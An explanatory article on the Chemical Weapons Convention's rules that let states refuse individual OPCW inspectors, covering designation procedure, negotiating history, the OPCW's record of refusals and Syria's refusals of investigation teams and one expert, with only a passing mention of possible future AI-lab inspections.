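# States' right to refuse individual OPCW inspectors, and what it implies for inspecting AI labs

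## What do OPCW inspectors do, and who employs them?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspections to check that its members comply. It entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the treaty and employs the inspectors. A state that has joined, known as a State Party, must open certain sites to inspection, but it may refuse any individual inspector without giving a reason. No international body exists to inspect artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories, but if governments ever set one up, they would face the same question of which inspectors to accept.

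At the end of 2024, the Convention had 193 States Parties. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed.

### What the Convention bans and which sites it opens

A State Party promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, use or transfer chemical weapons. It must destroy any it owns or has abandoned on another member's territory, and destroy its weapons factories or convert them to peaceful work, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background document for a United Nations conference.

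Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose, so the ban covers substances that its drafters never listed. Chlorine is legal at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. In February 2026 five European governments announced that they had concluded that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, replied that any toxic chemical, whatever its origin, counts as a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

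A chemical's intended purpose is hard to inspect, so the Convention also sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent VX. Schedule 2 holds chemicals that could be used in a weapons programme but have some legitimate uses, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A fourth category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals with equipment that might also suit weapons work.

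States Parties declare their relevant military and industrial sites, and the OPCW visits them in routine inspections to check the declarations. The Convention also lets a State Party request a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW visits a place on another State Party's territory at short notice. The state under suspicion cannot refuse the inspection itself. As of October 2025, no State Party had requested a challenge inspection.

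### The bodies that run the inspections

The OPCW's staff form its Technical Secretariat. The Director-General, currently Sabrina Dallafior, leads the Secretariat and issues a written mandate for every inspection. The Executive Council, made up of 41 elected member states, oversees the Secretariat and takes up disputes and suspected breaches. It can stop a challenge inspection, but only by a three-quarters majority. All the States Parties meet once a year in a Conference, which approves the budget.

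This arrangement limits what the Secretariat can do, despite its technical expertise. In March 2026, the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative in Sudan, where chemical weapons use had been alleged during the civil war.

Each State Party also runs a National Authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW and receives its inspection teams on the host government's behalf. The British one is part of the energy ministry and handles declarations, inspections and licensing, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

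### What is left to inspect

For its first 25 years, the OPCW spent much of its effort watching states destroy their chemical weapons. Eight states had declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States was the last to finish, when a plant at Blue Grass, Kentucky, processed the final munition on 7 July 2023. This abruptly changed the inspectors' work, as the OPCW's annual reports for 2023 (OPCW, 2024) and 2024 (OPCW, 2025) show. In the table below, an inspector-day is one day's work by one inspector.

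| Type of site or mission | Inspections, 2023 | Inspections, 2024 | Inspector-days, 2023 | Inspector-days, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons destruction plants | 31 | 7 | 2,572 | 163 |
| Weapons storage sites | 4 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Former weapons factories | 0 | 2 | 0 | 25 |
| Old and abandoned weapons | 17 | 20 | 290 | 299 |
| Non-routine missions | not counted | not counted | 740 | 820 |
| Schedule 1 sites | 11 | 11 | 202 | 229 |
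| Schedule 2 sites | 49 | 42 | 808 | 755 |
| Schedule 3 sites | 8 | 10 | 82 | 98 |
| Other chemical plants | 128 | 137 | 1,142 | 1,141 |
| Total | 248 | 229 | 5,908 | 3,530 |

Industrial and other declared chemical sites took 38% of inspectors' time in 2023 and 63% in 2024, although the number of days spent at them hardly changed. Their share rose because inspectors were no longer almost permanently present at American destruction plants. An OPCW team now typically inspects a chemical company with no connection to weapons.

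Inspectors still check munitions left over from the two world wars, including those that Japan abandoned in China, where they carried out 13 inspections in 2024. The largest remaining weapons task is in Syria, whose government fell in December 2024 after years of hiding part of its chemical weapons programme. More than 100 locations there may have been involved in the programme, and the Secretariat visited 20 of them between March 2025 and March 2026. In August 2026 its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

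A funding shortfall may soon limit this work. The budget provides for a return to 241 industry inspections in 2027, up from 200 in 2024, which the UK government welcomed in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. But by November 2026 the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December, Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. She also warned that operations might stop from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

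### A routine inspection of a chemical plant

Before inspecting a factory that makes a Schedule 2 chemical, the OPCW gives the host government at least 48 hours' notice under the Convention's Verification Annex, which sets out the rules for inspections. A small team then arrives at an agreed point of entry, carrying the Director-General's mandate. Officials from the National Authority meet the team and may stay with it throughout, as long as they do not delay or obstruct the work.

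At the factory, managers give a briefing of up to three hours on the site, its activities and its safety rules. The inspectors then walk through the plant, where they may look at the stores of raw material, the reaction vessels and the pipes between them, the control equipment and the waste treatment area. They compare production records with the state's declaration and interview employees while officials listen. The host's own people normally take any photographs or chemical samples the inspectors request. The visit lasts no more than 96 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Before leaving, the team goes over its preliminary findings with the hosts.

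Access is narrower at Schedule 3 sites and at the "other" chemical plants, which make up most of the programme. A visit there lasts up to 24 hours, and inspectors see records only if they and the host agree it would help. In 2024, inspecting one of these other plants took a little over eight inspector-days on average, or roughly four people for two days, compared with about 18 inspector-days for a Schedule 2 inspection.

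Inspections are meant to be cooperative. Inspectors check whether a declaration is accurate and whether the declared activity is legal, and the host is expected to help show that it is. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) describes the approach as "impartial fact finding", with as little intrusion as possible.

Visits to military sites can be much less comfortable. In January 2026 a team went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Syria's National Authority accompanied the inspectors, and the base commander, a brigadier general, was present. Officials told the team that the cylinders were gone and that they did not know where they were. The next day, the Syrian authorities said the cylinders had been removed in December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly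 destroyed them. This was one of the non-routine missions to Syria, and few host countries are in Syria's position, but it suggests that an inspector may learn the layout of a base, the name of its commander and roughly how well the government controls its stores.

### Who is on the team, and why a host might care

The OPCW began work in 1997 with 111 trained inspectors. Chemical production technologists and industrial chemists, the largest group, understand how a plant turns raw materials into products. Chemical weapons munitions specialists identify shells, bombs and their fillings. Analytical chemists test samples, and production logisticians track quantities through stores and records. Paramedics and doctors protect the team, since some inspectors work near live nerve agents. New recruits train outside their own specialities. The mandatory courses include practice with toxic chemicals,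 which the OPCW held in Slovakia and Serbia in 2024 and 2025.

Inspectors are sent because they have these skills, but the same skills might worry a host. A production technologist who can tell that a line of reactors is not making a weapons ingredient can probably also learn things a competitor would pay to know, such as how efficiently the line runs, which catalyst it uses and where the company has improved on the standard process. At a defence laboratory that makes small amounts of a Schedule 1 agent to test gas masks, which the Convention allows, a munitions specialist might learn which threats the host's army takes seriously and how well it can protect its soldiers.

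In its 2003 paper, the OPCW promises particular care with militarily and commercially sensitive information, and its staff work under confidentiality rules. But rules about documents and samples do less to control what an expert notices and remembers. A host that suspects an inspector of links to a foreign intelligence service or a rival firm may prefer a different inspector.

States can be very sensitive about such matters. One of the eight governments that declared chemical weapons has asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information. The OPCW's annual reports therefore list Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and "a State Party", even though that country's declared weapons no longer exist.

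### Employed by the OPCW, designated country by country

OPCW inspectors are international civil servants who answer to the organisation's Director-General and do not represent any government. Under bilateral arms control treaties such as New START, by contrast, American and Russian officials inspected each other's nuclear forces on behalf of their own side. Article VIII of the Convention forbids OPCW inspectors to seek or receive instructions from any government, including their own. It also obliges every State Party to respect the exclusively international character of their work and not to try to influence them. The Director-General must hire inspectors on the basis of efficiency, competence and integrity, with due regard to recruiting from a wide range of countries. Only citizens of States Parties are eligible. For official travel, inspectors carry a United Nations laissez-passer, a travel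 document that identifies the holder as an international official.

This is a legal status, and a sceptical host may not find it sufficient. Inspectors keep their nationality and had careers before they joined. A munitions specialist, for example, is likely to have trained in a country's armed forces. The OPCW's tenure policy sets a maximum of seven years, although the Director-General has been able to rehire former inspectors since November 2024, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). A host may reasonably wonder whom an inspector used to work for and who the next employer will be.

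An inspector employed by the OPCW can inspect a particular country only if that State Party has designated them. The Secretariat sends every State Party a list of proposed inspectors, and each government decides whom to accept. It sent the first list on 19 May 1997, three weeks after the Convention entered into force. Because each government decides separately, an inspector may be designated for almost every State Party and still be barred from one. A refusal does not end the inspector's employment, and the OPCW can send them elsewhere.

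The list is long because the OPCW does not divide its inspectors by region or type of site. Every government considers both the specialist in old artillery shells and the expert on pesticide plants, even if it has no old shells to inspect. The list also includes some headquarters staff, because the Secretariat wants their experience for unusual missions.

Designation is also separate from permission to enter a country. States Parties must give designated inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. By the end of May 2025, 144 States Parties had issued or promised such visas, or did not require visas. Another 29 gave visas valid for a year or less, and the remaining 20 had not replied or had sent information that did not apply to inspectors.

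The Director-General chooses the inspectors, but each host government can refuse to let individual inspectors work on its territory. Other states would have little reason to believe the findings if hosts picked their own inspectors, but some governments might never have agreed to open their factories and bases without a say in who came. Whether the treaty gets inspectors who are acceptable to hosts but not chosen by them depends on how governments use the right to refuse.

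## How does a state refuse an inspector?

A state refuses an inspector by writing to the Technical Secretariat, either when the Secretariat first proposes the person or at any later time. The rules are in Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, usually called the Verification Annex. A state cannot, however, have an inspector taken off a team once it knows the team is coming, and it must leave the Secretariat enough inspectors to do the work. The limit on timing is fairly precise, but the rules are vague about how many inspectors are enough.

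### The list and the first 30 days

Under paragraph 1, the Secretariat's list of proposed inspectors must give their names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and professional experience. The list also covers inspection assistants, who are the medical staff, security staff, administrators and interpreters supporting a team. A state can refuse assistants in the same way as inspectors.

The state must acknowledge the list immediately and then has 30 days to reply. Paragraph 2 requires it to confirm in writing that it accepts each person. If it does not reply, everyone on the list counts as designated, so a government cannot delay inspections just by ignoring the list.

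The 30 days run from the day the state acknowledges the list, not the day it arrives. The state must acknowledge the list "immediately", but the Convention does not say how soon that is. For notice of an inspection, by contrast, it gives the state one hour. Part II does not settle whether a state could delay its deadline by acknowledging the list late. The state might argue that its 30 days had not begun, and the Secretariat could reply that a state should not gain time by neglecting its duty to acknowledge.

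If the state refuses someone, that person may not take part in inspections on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, this includes ships and aircraft registered in the state, its military bases abroad and any territory it occupies. If the Secretariat needs more people, it proposes new names, and the state has another 30 days to consider them.

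Under paragraph 2, the state "may include the reason" for its refusal but doesn't have to. A government whose doubts come from secret intelligence can therefore refuse an inspector without risking the exposure of a source. But if it gives no reason, the Secretariat may be unable to tell a real security concern from an attempt to keep out a particularly capable inspector.

### Objecting to an inspector later

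Designation does not expire, but a state can object to a designated inspector at any time under paragraph 4, again in writing and without giving a reason. The objection takes effect 30 days after the Secretariat receives it, and until then the inspector can still work in that country.

As an exception, paragraph 5 bars a state from seeking to have any designated inspector removed from the team once the Director-General has notified it of an inspection. The following example, with invented dates, shows how the two paragraphs work together.

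| Date | What happens | Inspector X's status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The state acknowledges a list that includes X | Proposed |
| 31 March | The 30 days end without a refusal | Designated |
| 10 May | The Secretariat receives the state's objection to X | Still designated |
| 20 May | The Director-General notifies the state of an inspection and names X as a team member | Still designated |
| 9 June | The objection takes effect | No longer designated |

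Suppose the inspection is at a plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical. With 48 hours' notice, the team could arrive on 22 May and finish its 96 hours at the plant by about 26 May, two weeks before the objection takes effect. X may therefore take part, and the state is not allowed to ask the Secretariat to send someone else. But the Director-General has known about the objection since 10 May and could choose another inspector to avoid a quarrel.

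According to the U.S. government, paragraph 5 is meant to stop states from using the right of refusal to delay or hinder an inspection. A state learns from the notification which site the team will visit and who is on the team. Without paragraph 5, a state with something to hide could wait for the notification, object to the team's only munitions specialist and use the delay to clear the site.

This protection has a drawback for an honest host. If the host learns on 21 May that X has been passing secrets to a rival, it must still let X in on 22 May. Its officials can accompany the team throughout, and if it thinks an inspector has abused their immunities, it can raise this with the Director-General. But it cannot arrest X, because inspectors have the same protection from arrest as diplomats. Their papers are also protected. A government with doubts about an inspector therefore has good reason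 to refuse them early.

The text is less clear about an inspection that runs past the date an objection takes effect. The Director-General might send the notification on 8 June and the team arrive on 10 June, the day after X's designation ended. Paragraph 3 allows only designated inspectors to carry out inspections. But paragraph 4 makes the right to object "subject to" paragraph 5, which protects a team from changes once the state has been notified. The state could answer that it objected in May, before the notification, and has not tried to change the team since. Either reading is possible, and the Secretariat can avoid the problem by leaving X off the team.

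### Refusing an inspector and refusing a visa

Paragraph 10 gives the state the same 30 days to provide the inspectors' two-year visas. As the U.S. government points out, a state therefore has to process the visas while it is still deciding whom to accept.

A state has a right to refuse an inspector under paragraph 2 or 4. But if it accepts an inspector and then withholds the visa, it breaks paragraph 10, and if the inspector is on a team it has been told to expect, it also breaks its duty to let the team in immediately. The practical result may be the same, since the inspector stays at home either way. Visas also expire, whereas designation continues until the state objects, so a designated inspector may be unable to travel only because nobody has renewed the visa.

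### How many refusals are too many?

The Convention sets no maximum number of refusals. Paragraph 6 instead requires the number of inspectors a state has accepted to be "sufficient to allow for availability and rotation of appropriate numbers", but does not define "sufficient" or "appropriate". The U.S. government explains that the aim was to stop states from using refusals to interfere with inspections, without imposing a specific number.

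There is a case for leaving the number open. A country with two small chemical plants needs fewer inspectors than one with hundreds of declared sites, and the right number changes as the work changes. Inspectors' skills also matter. If a state accepts 90 inspectors out of 100 but refuses every expert on chemical munitions, it has probably left too few people to examine old shells, even if enough remain to visit its pesticide factories. A fixed limit on refusals of, say, 10% would not prevent this. But without any limit, a state can always claim that the remaining inspectors are enough.

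Under paragraph 7, the Director-General must refer refusals to the Executive Council if he or she thinks they are preventing the designation of enough inspectors or otherwise hampering the Secretariat's work. The second ground is broad enough that even one refusal might meet it, if the inspector had a rare skill that an inspection needed.

Read literally, paragraph 7 applies only when a state refuses *proposed* inspectors, not when it objects to inspectors it has already accepted. The U.S. government does not draw this distinction and treats the paragraph as a way to deal with any abuse of the right to refuse. The distinction probably matters little, because Article VIII of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* separately obliges the OPCW's Secretariat to tell the Council about any problem it meets in doing its job.

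Because paragraph 7 does not specify what the Council should do next, the Council has to rely on its general powers under Article VIII, which cover "abuse of the rights provided for under this Convention". It must consult the state concerned and can ask it to put things right by a deadline. If that fails, it can inform all States Parties, take the matter to their annual Conference or recommend measures to the Conference. In especially grave and urgent cases, it must take the matter directly to the United Nations General Assembly and Security Council.

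These powers mostly let the Council apply pressure. The text does not allow the Council to overrule a refusal and designate the inspector itself, nor does it suspend the refusal while the Council discusses it. A decision on a matter of substance needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41, so 14 members can block it by voting against it or abstaining. When the Council considers whether to stop a challenge inspection, the requesting state and the state to be inspected may not take part in the decision. Paragraph 7 has no such rule, so a state with a seat on the Council could apparently vote on its own refusals.

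### Sites on another state's territory

Some sites belong to one state but stand on the territory of another. If both states are members, paragraph 9 requires both to have accepted the inspectors. For an inspection of an American military base in Germany, for example, the Secretariat would need inspectors designated for both the United States and Germany, and either government could have refused any of them. The Director-General must notify both governments at the same time. The United States would have the main responsibility for the inspection, while Germany would have to help the team reach the base and do its work.

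According to the U.S. government, the negotiators generally understood this rule to cover military bases and other government property, not every foreign-owned site. If an American company owns a chemical plant in Germany, Germany is responsible for the plant, and only Germany can decide whether to accept an inspector there.

If the host country has not joined the Convention, as with Egypt or Israel, the treaty does not bind it and it can refuse any inspector. Paragraph 20 requires the member state that has the base to take "all necessary measures" to persuade the host to accept the inspectors. If the host still refuses, the member state must show that it made every effort, and if it did, it has not broken the Convention. Even if the host lets the inspectors in, it does not have to give them diplomatic immunity unless the member state can obtain it for them.

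Paragraph 21 covers the reverse case, where a non-member controls a site inside a member state. The member state must again do all it can to get the inspectors in. It has less excuse for failing, since the foreign government is there with its permission.

If inspectors do not get access during a challenge inspection, the member state under suspicion must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

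### Challenge inspections

Challenge inspections have a separate list of inspectors. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, the Director-General draws it up from the inspectors and assistants who already do routine work. The list must be large enough to allow a choice of people and should include as many parts of the world as possible. States then accept or refuse each person by the same procedure as for routine inspections. A government could therefore accept an inspector for routine visits to chemical plants but refuse the same person for a challenge inspection, which might take place at a secret military site.

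A challenge inspection gives the host much less time. It may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The notification names the team, but by then paragraph 5 bars the host from asking for changes. Objecting at the first rumours of a request would also be of little use, because an objection takes effect only after 30 days. A state therefore has to decide well in advance which inspectors it would trust in a crisis.

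Part X also bars citizens of the requesting state and of the inspected state from the inspection team. If France requested a challenge inspection in Brazil, the Director-General could not send French or Brazilian inspectors, even if both governments had accepted them. The rule keeps the accuser's citizens from searching the host's site, and it means other members don't have to trust the host's own citizens. The designation rules in Part II contain no such ban for routine inspections.

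Once the team has arrived, the two sides negotiate how much access the inspectors will have, a process known as managed access. The host may cover equipment and log off computers, and in exceptional cases it may allow only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site. It must make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden places have nothing to do with the suspected breach. A host that missed its chance to refuse an inspector can therefore sometimes keep that person out of a particular room, though not out of the country.

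The requesting state can propose an observer to watch the inspection, either one of its own citizens or someone from another member state. An observer is not an inspector and does not go through the designation procedure. Under Article IX of the main treaty, the host should accept the observer "as a rule", but it can refuse. If it does, the inspection team must record the refusal in its final report, which goes to all the States Parties.

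Refusing an observer can therefore hurt a host politically, because every other member will learn of it and may wonder what the host wanted to hide. Part II has no similar rule for inspectors. This is a little surprising, since losing a key inspector could harm an investigation more than losing an observer. The difference may exist because a host refuses an observer in the middle of a dispute but has to refuse an inspector in advance.

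### How the negotiators settled on these rules

The Convention's drafters considered a narrower right of refusal. They negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, working from a shared draft called the "rolling text", in which square brackets marked wording still in dispute. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) explains that they had agreed on the draft's structure in 1984 and kept revising it.

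The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) contained two sets of draft rules for accepting inspectors. For ordinary inspections, a state was to say within about 30 days whether it accepted each person, and only those it explicitly accepted would be designated. For challenge inspections, silence would have counted as acceptance, but the negotiators disagreed about when a state could refuse. One proposal in brackets allowed refusal "only in cases affecting its national interest", while a rival proposal omitted that condition. A footnote recorded the view that the negotiators needed to consider measures against arbitrary refusals.

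That draft also barred more nationalities of inspector from challenge inspections than the final Convention does. The Convention excludes citizens of the requesting and inspected states. The draft also excluded citizens of any other member that the requesting state had named as involved in the case. If one country accused another of making nerve agents with help from a third, citizens of all three would have been ineligible.

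Fears of losing secrets help explain why states wanted a say over individual inspectors. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991), written a year before the negotiations ended, described worries about both trade secrets and national security. Some developing countries were reluctant to accept intrusive inspections, and support was growing within the US administration for a limited right to refuse challenge inspections altogether. Greco treated the rules on designating inspectors as a complement to the inspectors' duty to collect only the information they needed. Several nuclear and conventional arms agreements already gave the inspected side some power to reject individual inspectors.

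Important parts of the treaty remained open until late in the talks. In January 1992, the committee's chairman was still consulting delegations about challenge inspections and how the Executive Council would make decisions (Conference on Disarmament, 1992). By 10 August, the ten paragraphs had their current wording (Conference on Disarmament, *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 1992).

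The 1992 text no longer included the "national interest" condition. That condition might not have achieved much anyway, because a government could nearly always claim that an inspector it disliked affected its national interest, and this would have been hard to disprove. The 1992 text made silence count as acceptance for all inspections. It also added two limits that the 1989 rules for ordinary inspections lacked. A state could no longer change a team after notification, and it had to leave enough inspectors available. The earlier draft would have sent only "repeated" refusals to the Council. The new one removed that word and made the test whether refusals were impeding the Secretariat's work. The final rules therefore restrict the timing and effects of refusals, but leave the reasons to each government.

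### Can a state refuse a whole nationality?

Part II does not forbid a state to refuse inspectors because of their nationality. The list of inspectors must give each person's nationality, and a state does not have to explain a refusal, so it would be hard to penalize one for its reason. Part X contains a ban based on nationality, which shows that the drafters could have written one into Part II. On the wording alone, a state could probably refuse every inspector from a rival country, as long as enough other inspectors remained.

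The best argument against refusing all inspectors of one nationality comes from Article VIII, with its rules on inspectors' international status and on recruiting from a wide range of countries. A government that refuses all of a country's citizens is treating them as that country's agents, whatever their individual records. If many governments did so, the OPCW would also find it harder to use a diverse staff. But these are general principles, and Article VIII does not say that they override the specific right to refuse in Part II.

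The procedure applies to each inspector individually, so a state does not appear to be able to refuse a whole nationality in a single refusal. It has to check every new list and refuse the inspectors of that nationality within 30 days. If it misses that deadline, they become designated, and it must then object and wait another 30 days.

Other governments may never find out that a state has objected to a designated inspector. Paragraph 4 requires the Secretariat to tell the objecting state that the designation has been withdrawn, but does not require it to tell the other States Parties, the inspector's home government or even the inspector.

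## Which inspectors have states refused, and why?

Many governments have refused inspectors, but the OPCW has not said which ones or how many people they turned down. The most useful public account is one paragraph in the OPCW's 2003 background paper on inspections, which covers the organisation's first five and a half years. The Secretariat saw three kinds of refusal. Some states excluded citizens of particular countries, some excluded their own citizens, and some objected to particular individuals.

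States do not have to explain their refusals, so the Secretariat was partly guessing when it wrote that the reasons "appear to fall into categories". Presumably it looked for patterns. Nationality is the obvious explanation if a government refuses every inspector from one country, but the objection is probably personal if it refuses one inspector and accepts a dozen of their compatriots. Some inspectors may be the only ones from their country, and an outsider cannot tell which of these reasons applies to them.

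### Citizens of particular countries

Some states refused inspectors from countries whose citizens, in the Secretariat's words, "would pose problems" for the host. The most obvious problem is spying. If two neighbours have a border dispute, each may assume that the other's munitions specialists still talk to their former army colleagues, regardless of their OPCW contracts.

A state may also have reasons to refuse an inspector that are unrelated to the inspector's loyalty. If the inspector's country and the host have no diplomatic relations, the inspector has no embassy to turn to after an accident or an accusation. The host may doubt that it can protect a citizen of a country its public hates. It may also fear criticism at home for letting a rival's citizens into a military base, even if its security service has no objection.

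### A state's own citizens

The Secretariat explained these refusals on legal grounds, saying that the inspectors could not receive privileges and immunities in their own country. A government that accepted its own citizen as an inspector would have to give that person partial immunity from its police and courts, which states are generally reluctant to do. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, for example, a diplomat who is a citizen of the host country normally has immunity only for official acts.

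When a state refuses its own citizens as inspectors, it can also protect them. Without immunity, a Brazilian inspecting a Brazilian factory might have to hand over a notebook to the police or face prosecution under a secrecy law. Other governments have little reason to complain, since they might not be convinced if a Brazilian inspector cleared Brazil. The Convention bars the inspected state's citizens from serving as inspectors on challenge inspections.

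Refusals of this kind therefore need not involve distrust, so a count of refusals is hard to interpret. One country might refuse ten of its own citizens because its law requires it to, while another refuses ten foreigners because it thinks they are spies.

### Particular individuals

The Secretariat did not say why states objected to particular inspectors. A government might notice from the list of proposed inspectors that one had a career in military intelligence or recently worked for a competitor of its largest chemical company. It might also have its own intelligence about the person, or remember a quarrel during an earlier visit.

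These refusals do not seem to have followed any known leak. By the end of 2002 the OPCW had carried out more than 1,300 inspections, and it reported that no breach of confidentiality had occurred during any of them. That record would not reassure every host, because a company may never discover that an inspector described its process to a rival. A government that refuses an inspector is usually acting on a suspicion it cannot test.

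### Two governments that changed course

In two cases the Secretariat told a government that too few designated inspectors were left, which could cause operational problems. Both governments took "appropriate corrective measures". The OPCW did not say what these were, but the governments probably accepted some of the inspectors they had refused or approved more of the newly proposed ones. The OPCW did not describe a referral to the Executive Council in either case.

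This suggests that a private conversation is the remedy that works in practice. A government may not realise how many inspectors it has refused, especially if its security service considers each name separately and nobody keeps a total, but the Secretariat can see the total. A government can also change its mind more easily in private than in front of the Council's 41 members, who cannot overrule a refusal anyway.

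But two successes are not much evidence. The OPCW did not say how many governments it had approached, so it may have persuaded two out of two or two out of ten. The two it persuaded presumably wanted inspections to go smoothly, whereas a government with something to hide might be pleased to learn that its refusals were causing problems.

Some later evidence suggests that refusals have not become a serious obstacle. In its 2025 report on readiness for challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, the OPCW listed the missing arrangements that could seriously affect its ability to respond. Some states had not arranged suitable visas, and others had not named points of entry, cleared the OPCW's aircraft or told it which radio frequencies its teams could use. The list did not include refusals of inspectors, perhaps because they cause little trouble or because the Secretariat still prefers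 to deal with them in private.

### What the secrecy hides

No public count of refusals by state appears to exist. The OPCW has been more open about other kinds of friction with hosts. Its *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998) lists 37 inspections in 1997 at which hosts restricted the team's equipment.

There are good reasons to treat people differently from equipment. An inspector publicly known to have been refused might come under suspicion everywhere, even if the only reason was nationality. A government named in a report might feel obliged to defend a refusal it would otherwise have reversed.

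Still, outsiders cannot tell whether "many" meant 20 states or 100, out of the 151 that belonged to the Convention in early 2003. They also do not know whether those states had anything to inspect. By the end of 2002, OPCW teams had inspected sites in only 51 countries. A refusal may complicate every visit to a country with dozens of chemical plants, but it has almost no effect on the OPCW's work if the country has no declared sites.

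It is also unclear whether states refuse munitions specialists more often than industrial chemists, whether rivals retaliate by refusing each other's citizens, and whether refusals have increased since 2003 as relations between Russia and the West have worsened. The public evidence doesn't show whether abuse of the right to refuse is common or rare.

### Visas as a second gate

A designated inspector still needs a visa to enter the country. The OPCW reported that it obtained 397 visas in 1997 and had no problems with any State Party. In 1999 it received 1,026 of the two-year visas that the Convention requires, but only 15 of the 128 States Parties issued them, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (2000).

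The 1999 figure probably makes states look less cooperative than they were. Some states did not require visas from inspectors, and two-year visas issued in 1998 would still have been valid. The two reports may also describe different things, since it is easier to get visas for a team about to travel than for some 200 inspectors, most of whom may never visit.

Later figures cover all the States Parties and are easier to compare.

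| Visa arrangements for inspectors | States Parties, March 2003 | States Parties, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas issued or promised, or no visa required | 100 (66%) | 144 (75%) |
| Only shorter or more limited visas | 21 (14%) | 29 (15%) |
| No reply or incomplete information | 30 (20%) | 20 (10%) |

Most of the remaining problems are probably bureaucratic. In 2003, for example, the OPCW was buying extra United Nations travel documents because inspectors were running out of pages for visas. Two documents gave an inspector room for visas to about 64 countries. By then visa delays had forced the OPCW to postpone only one mission, and it had settled that case by November 2001.

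All those inspections were routine or otherwise planned. But in a short-notice challenge inspection, the host could keep out an inspector who had no visa and make the refusal look like a processing delay. A last-minute application would also reveal to the government that a team was coming and who was on it. In 2025 the Secretariat suggested that states could waive the visa requirement in such an emergency for inspectors carrying United Nations travel documents.

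### Syria refuses a whole team

Syria is the best-documented case of a government using visas to keep OPCW staff out. In June 2018, States Parties voted to create the Investigation and Identification Team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Syrian government and its ally Russia opposed the decision. According to Gulf Times, Syria's deputy foreign minister, Faysal Mekdad, wrote to the OPCW in 2019 that Syria would not give the team's members visas. He also objected to the team seeing confidential information about Syria's chemical weapons.

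Syria rejected the investigation team's mandate, saying it did not recognise the decision that had created the team. The OPCW therefore could not have solved the problem by proposing different investigators. The Convention's procedure for refusing inspectors does not cover such a case, because it lets a state reject a named person but not the OPCW's reason for sending them.

The team still published three reports on five attacks by February 2023 and identified Syria's armed forces as the perpetrators of all five, according to the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023).

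### Syria refuses one expert

Syria's later refusal of a single expert delayed the OPCW's work more. The expert belonged to the Declaration Assessment Team, which had been trying since 2014 to resolve gaps in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. Syria had accepted this team and held 24 rounds of consultations with it before the refusal.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021) describes how the dispute began. The Secretariat had wanted to hold the next round in Damascus in May 2021. Syria did not reply until 16 August, when it offered dates in October. On 3 September it told the Secretariat that it had not approved visas for the whole team, and then confirmed that it was refusing one member. The Secretariat asked it to reconsider, but Syria refused again on 23 September.

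The Secretariat replied the same day that the expert had worked in Syria many times over the previous seven years and that Syria had no right to choose the Secretariat's experts. It would not send the team without all its members. Instead, it invited Syrian officials to The Hague for a meeting of three or four days, but said this could not replace work in Syria.

The Secretariat did not say exactly which rules it relied on. One of them was probably United Nations Security Council Resolution 2118, which in 2013 required Syria to accept personnel designated by the OPCW or the United Nations. An ordinary State Party has more freedom, because it can object to a designated inspector at any time.

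According to the United Nations, Syria continued to refuse the team's lead technical expert, and its foreign minister made the expert's exclusion a condition for holding the next round of consultations. The two sides exchanged letters, and the team did some limited work in Syria in April 2023, but the full consultations did not take place until 30 October that year, more than two and a half years after the previous round. The United Nations' *‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist in Syria’s Dossier on Dual-Use Chemical Agents* reports that a United Nations official told the Security Council that "all required" experts had taken part. That wording does not settle whether the expert Syria had refused was among them.

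Syria achieved more by blocking one person than by blocking a whole team, partly because the teams had different jobs. Investigators who want to know who carried out an attack can interview witnesses who have left the country and analyse samples taken elsewhere, but a team checking a declaration needs to see the sites and question the officials who ran them. The Secretariat also chose not to send the declaration team without its expert.

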